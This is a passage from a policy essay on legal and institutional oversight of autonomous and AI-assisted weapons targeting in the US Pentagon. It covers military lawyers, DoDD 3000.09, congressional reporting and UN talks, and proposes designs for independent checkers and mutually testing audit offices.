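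**Military lawyers** advise commanders on whether a strike is legal. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought new ones for the Navy. He said that the incumbents were not well suited to the work and that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but the successors know that their predecessors were removed.

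Congress wrote the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022, so the department can't lawfully abolish it without Congress. It is unclear how much capacity the center still has. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, an article in the campaigning outlet Common Dreams, describes the Pentagon's wider civilian-protection effort as dismantled and links this to Hegseth's emphasis on "maximum lethality" and his dislike of restrictive rules of engagement.

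In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth which civilian-harm staff covered autonomous weapons and targeting software, and whether the group developing autonomous warfare had any such staff of its own (Gallego (2026)). The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update, according to NDTV. Commanders may now have more written guidance on civilian harm but fewer specialists to consult.

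New institutions could make weapons testers less independent of the forces that use the weapons. A Senate bill would give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers who work beside the users can find practical faults sooner, but their commander has reason to want the weapon to pass.

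### What the rules require

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. If a second source of evidence is available in time, ignoring it could breach the duty to verify. But Article 57 doesn't require a second source or set rules on who must control it.

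Some of these precautions may be possible only at the design stage. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects AI to widen both the targets and the settings. Once such a weapon selects its own target, the operator may not know what it will hit or when. The argument for designers' duties follows from this, because whoever sets the target profile and the sensor's sensitivity has already decided what verification will take place. In an approval loop, an engineer who leaves no room in the display for daytime footage has similarly decided how the farmhouse will be verified.

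The legal difficulty is that an engineer working years before a war is not obviously planning an attack. Spreading the duty could also let the commander and vendor blame each other, so it makes more sense to give each the checks only they can make. NSPM-11 keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, which is reasonable only if they can examine the evidence the software shows them.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with "transparent feedback on system status". It also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. These are useful duties for a display's designer, but a clear display can still leave out important evidence, such as children being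 taken to school.

Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a similar group must approve them again before units receive them. The working group that advises these officials includes DOT&E and the department's general counsel, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Every member works within the Pentagon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a loophole that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised.

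Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a further duty to report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports reach people outside the executive branch, but the Pentagon writes them and so chooses what information Congress sees in them.

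Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon under the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new text appears to be public.

International rules are further behind. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They may recommend making it binding but have no mandate to negotiate a treaty (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the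 proposed approach, and the convention works by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

None of these rules requires a verification channel outside the curator's control. The House bill that would require a second source that does not use AI comes closest, but the same ruler could control both.

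### What independence costs

Every outside checker who sees a secret file might leak it. A government can limit this risk by clearing a small pool of judges and legislative auditors in advance, for fixed terms that the executive can't cut short without a court's agreement. The checkers can then see a few complete files, drawn by lot, which is safer than giving many people access to everything. But the total numbers of reviews, refusals and waivers shouldn't be secret, because they would reveal little about any one weapon. In 2023 DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* described months of unanswered questions about how the Pentagon was applying the directive.

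Delay can also kill, especially when drones are already attacking a base. In a memo signed in September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the danger of waiting when they decide on counter-drone equipment. The memo concerns getting the equipment to units and doesn't change the rules for using it. It says legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days and requires a signed explanation for every refusal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Deadlines and explanations are sensible requirements for checkers, but if only refusals need a signed explanation, a busy official will find it easier to approve, so approvals should require one too.

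Adding more checkers can lead to deadlock. Suppose each checker has a 5 per cent chance of being under a curator's control and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of lawful requests, independently of the others. The third column adds a 2 per cent chance that a ruler controls them all:

| Consent needed from | Curator controls enough checkers | With the ruler's 2% added | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
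| One checker | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 2.2% | 19% |
| All of three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three checkers to approve would block about 81 of the panel's 300 lawful requests, compared with eight if any two are enough. If a ruler might control all three, the stricter rule adds very little safety. Placing one checker under a court or legislature would be better, because it reduces the 2 per cent chance that the ruler controls them all.

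Checkers can also be captured gradually, without anyone giving them an order. An auditor may hope for a job with the vendor, or grow friendly with the officers whose files he reads every week. Fixed terms that the ruler can't renew remove the temptation to seek reappointment by pleasing the ruler, and a ban on working for the vendor for some years afterwards removes the temptation to seek a job there. Assigning auditors to files by lot makes it harder for anyone to cultivate the auditor who will review a particular file.

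Two audit offices that answer to different institutions can test each other, so keeping them independent doesn't require an endless chain of auditors above auditors. The legislature's auditor can slip a few altered files into the ministry's sample, and the ministry's auditor can do the same to the legislature's. If either office keeps approving files that the other has altered, both the legislature and the ministry will know that it has stopped looking.
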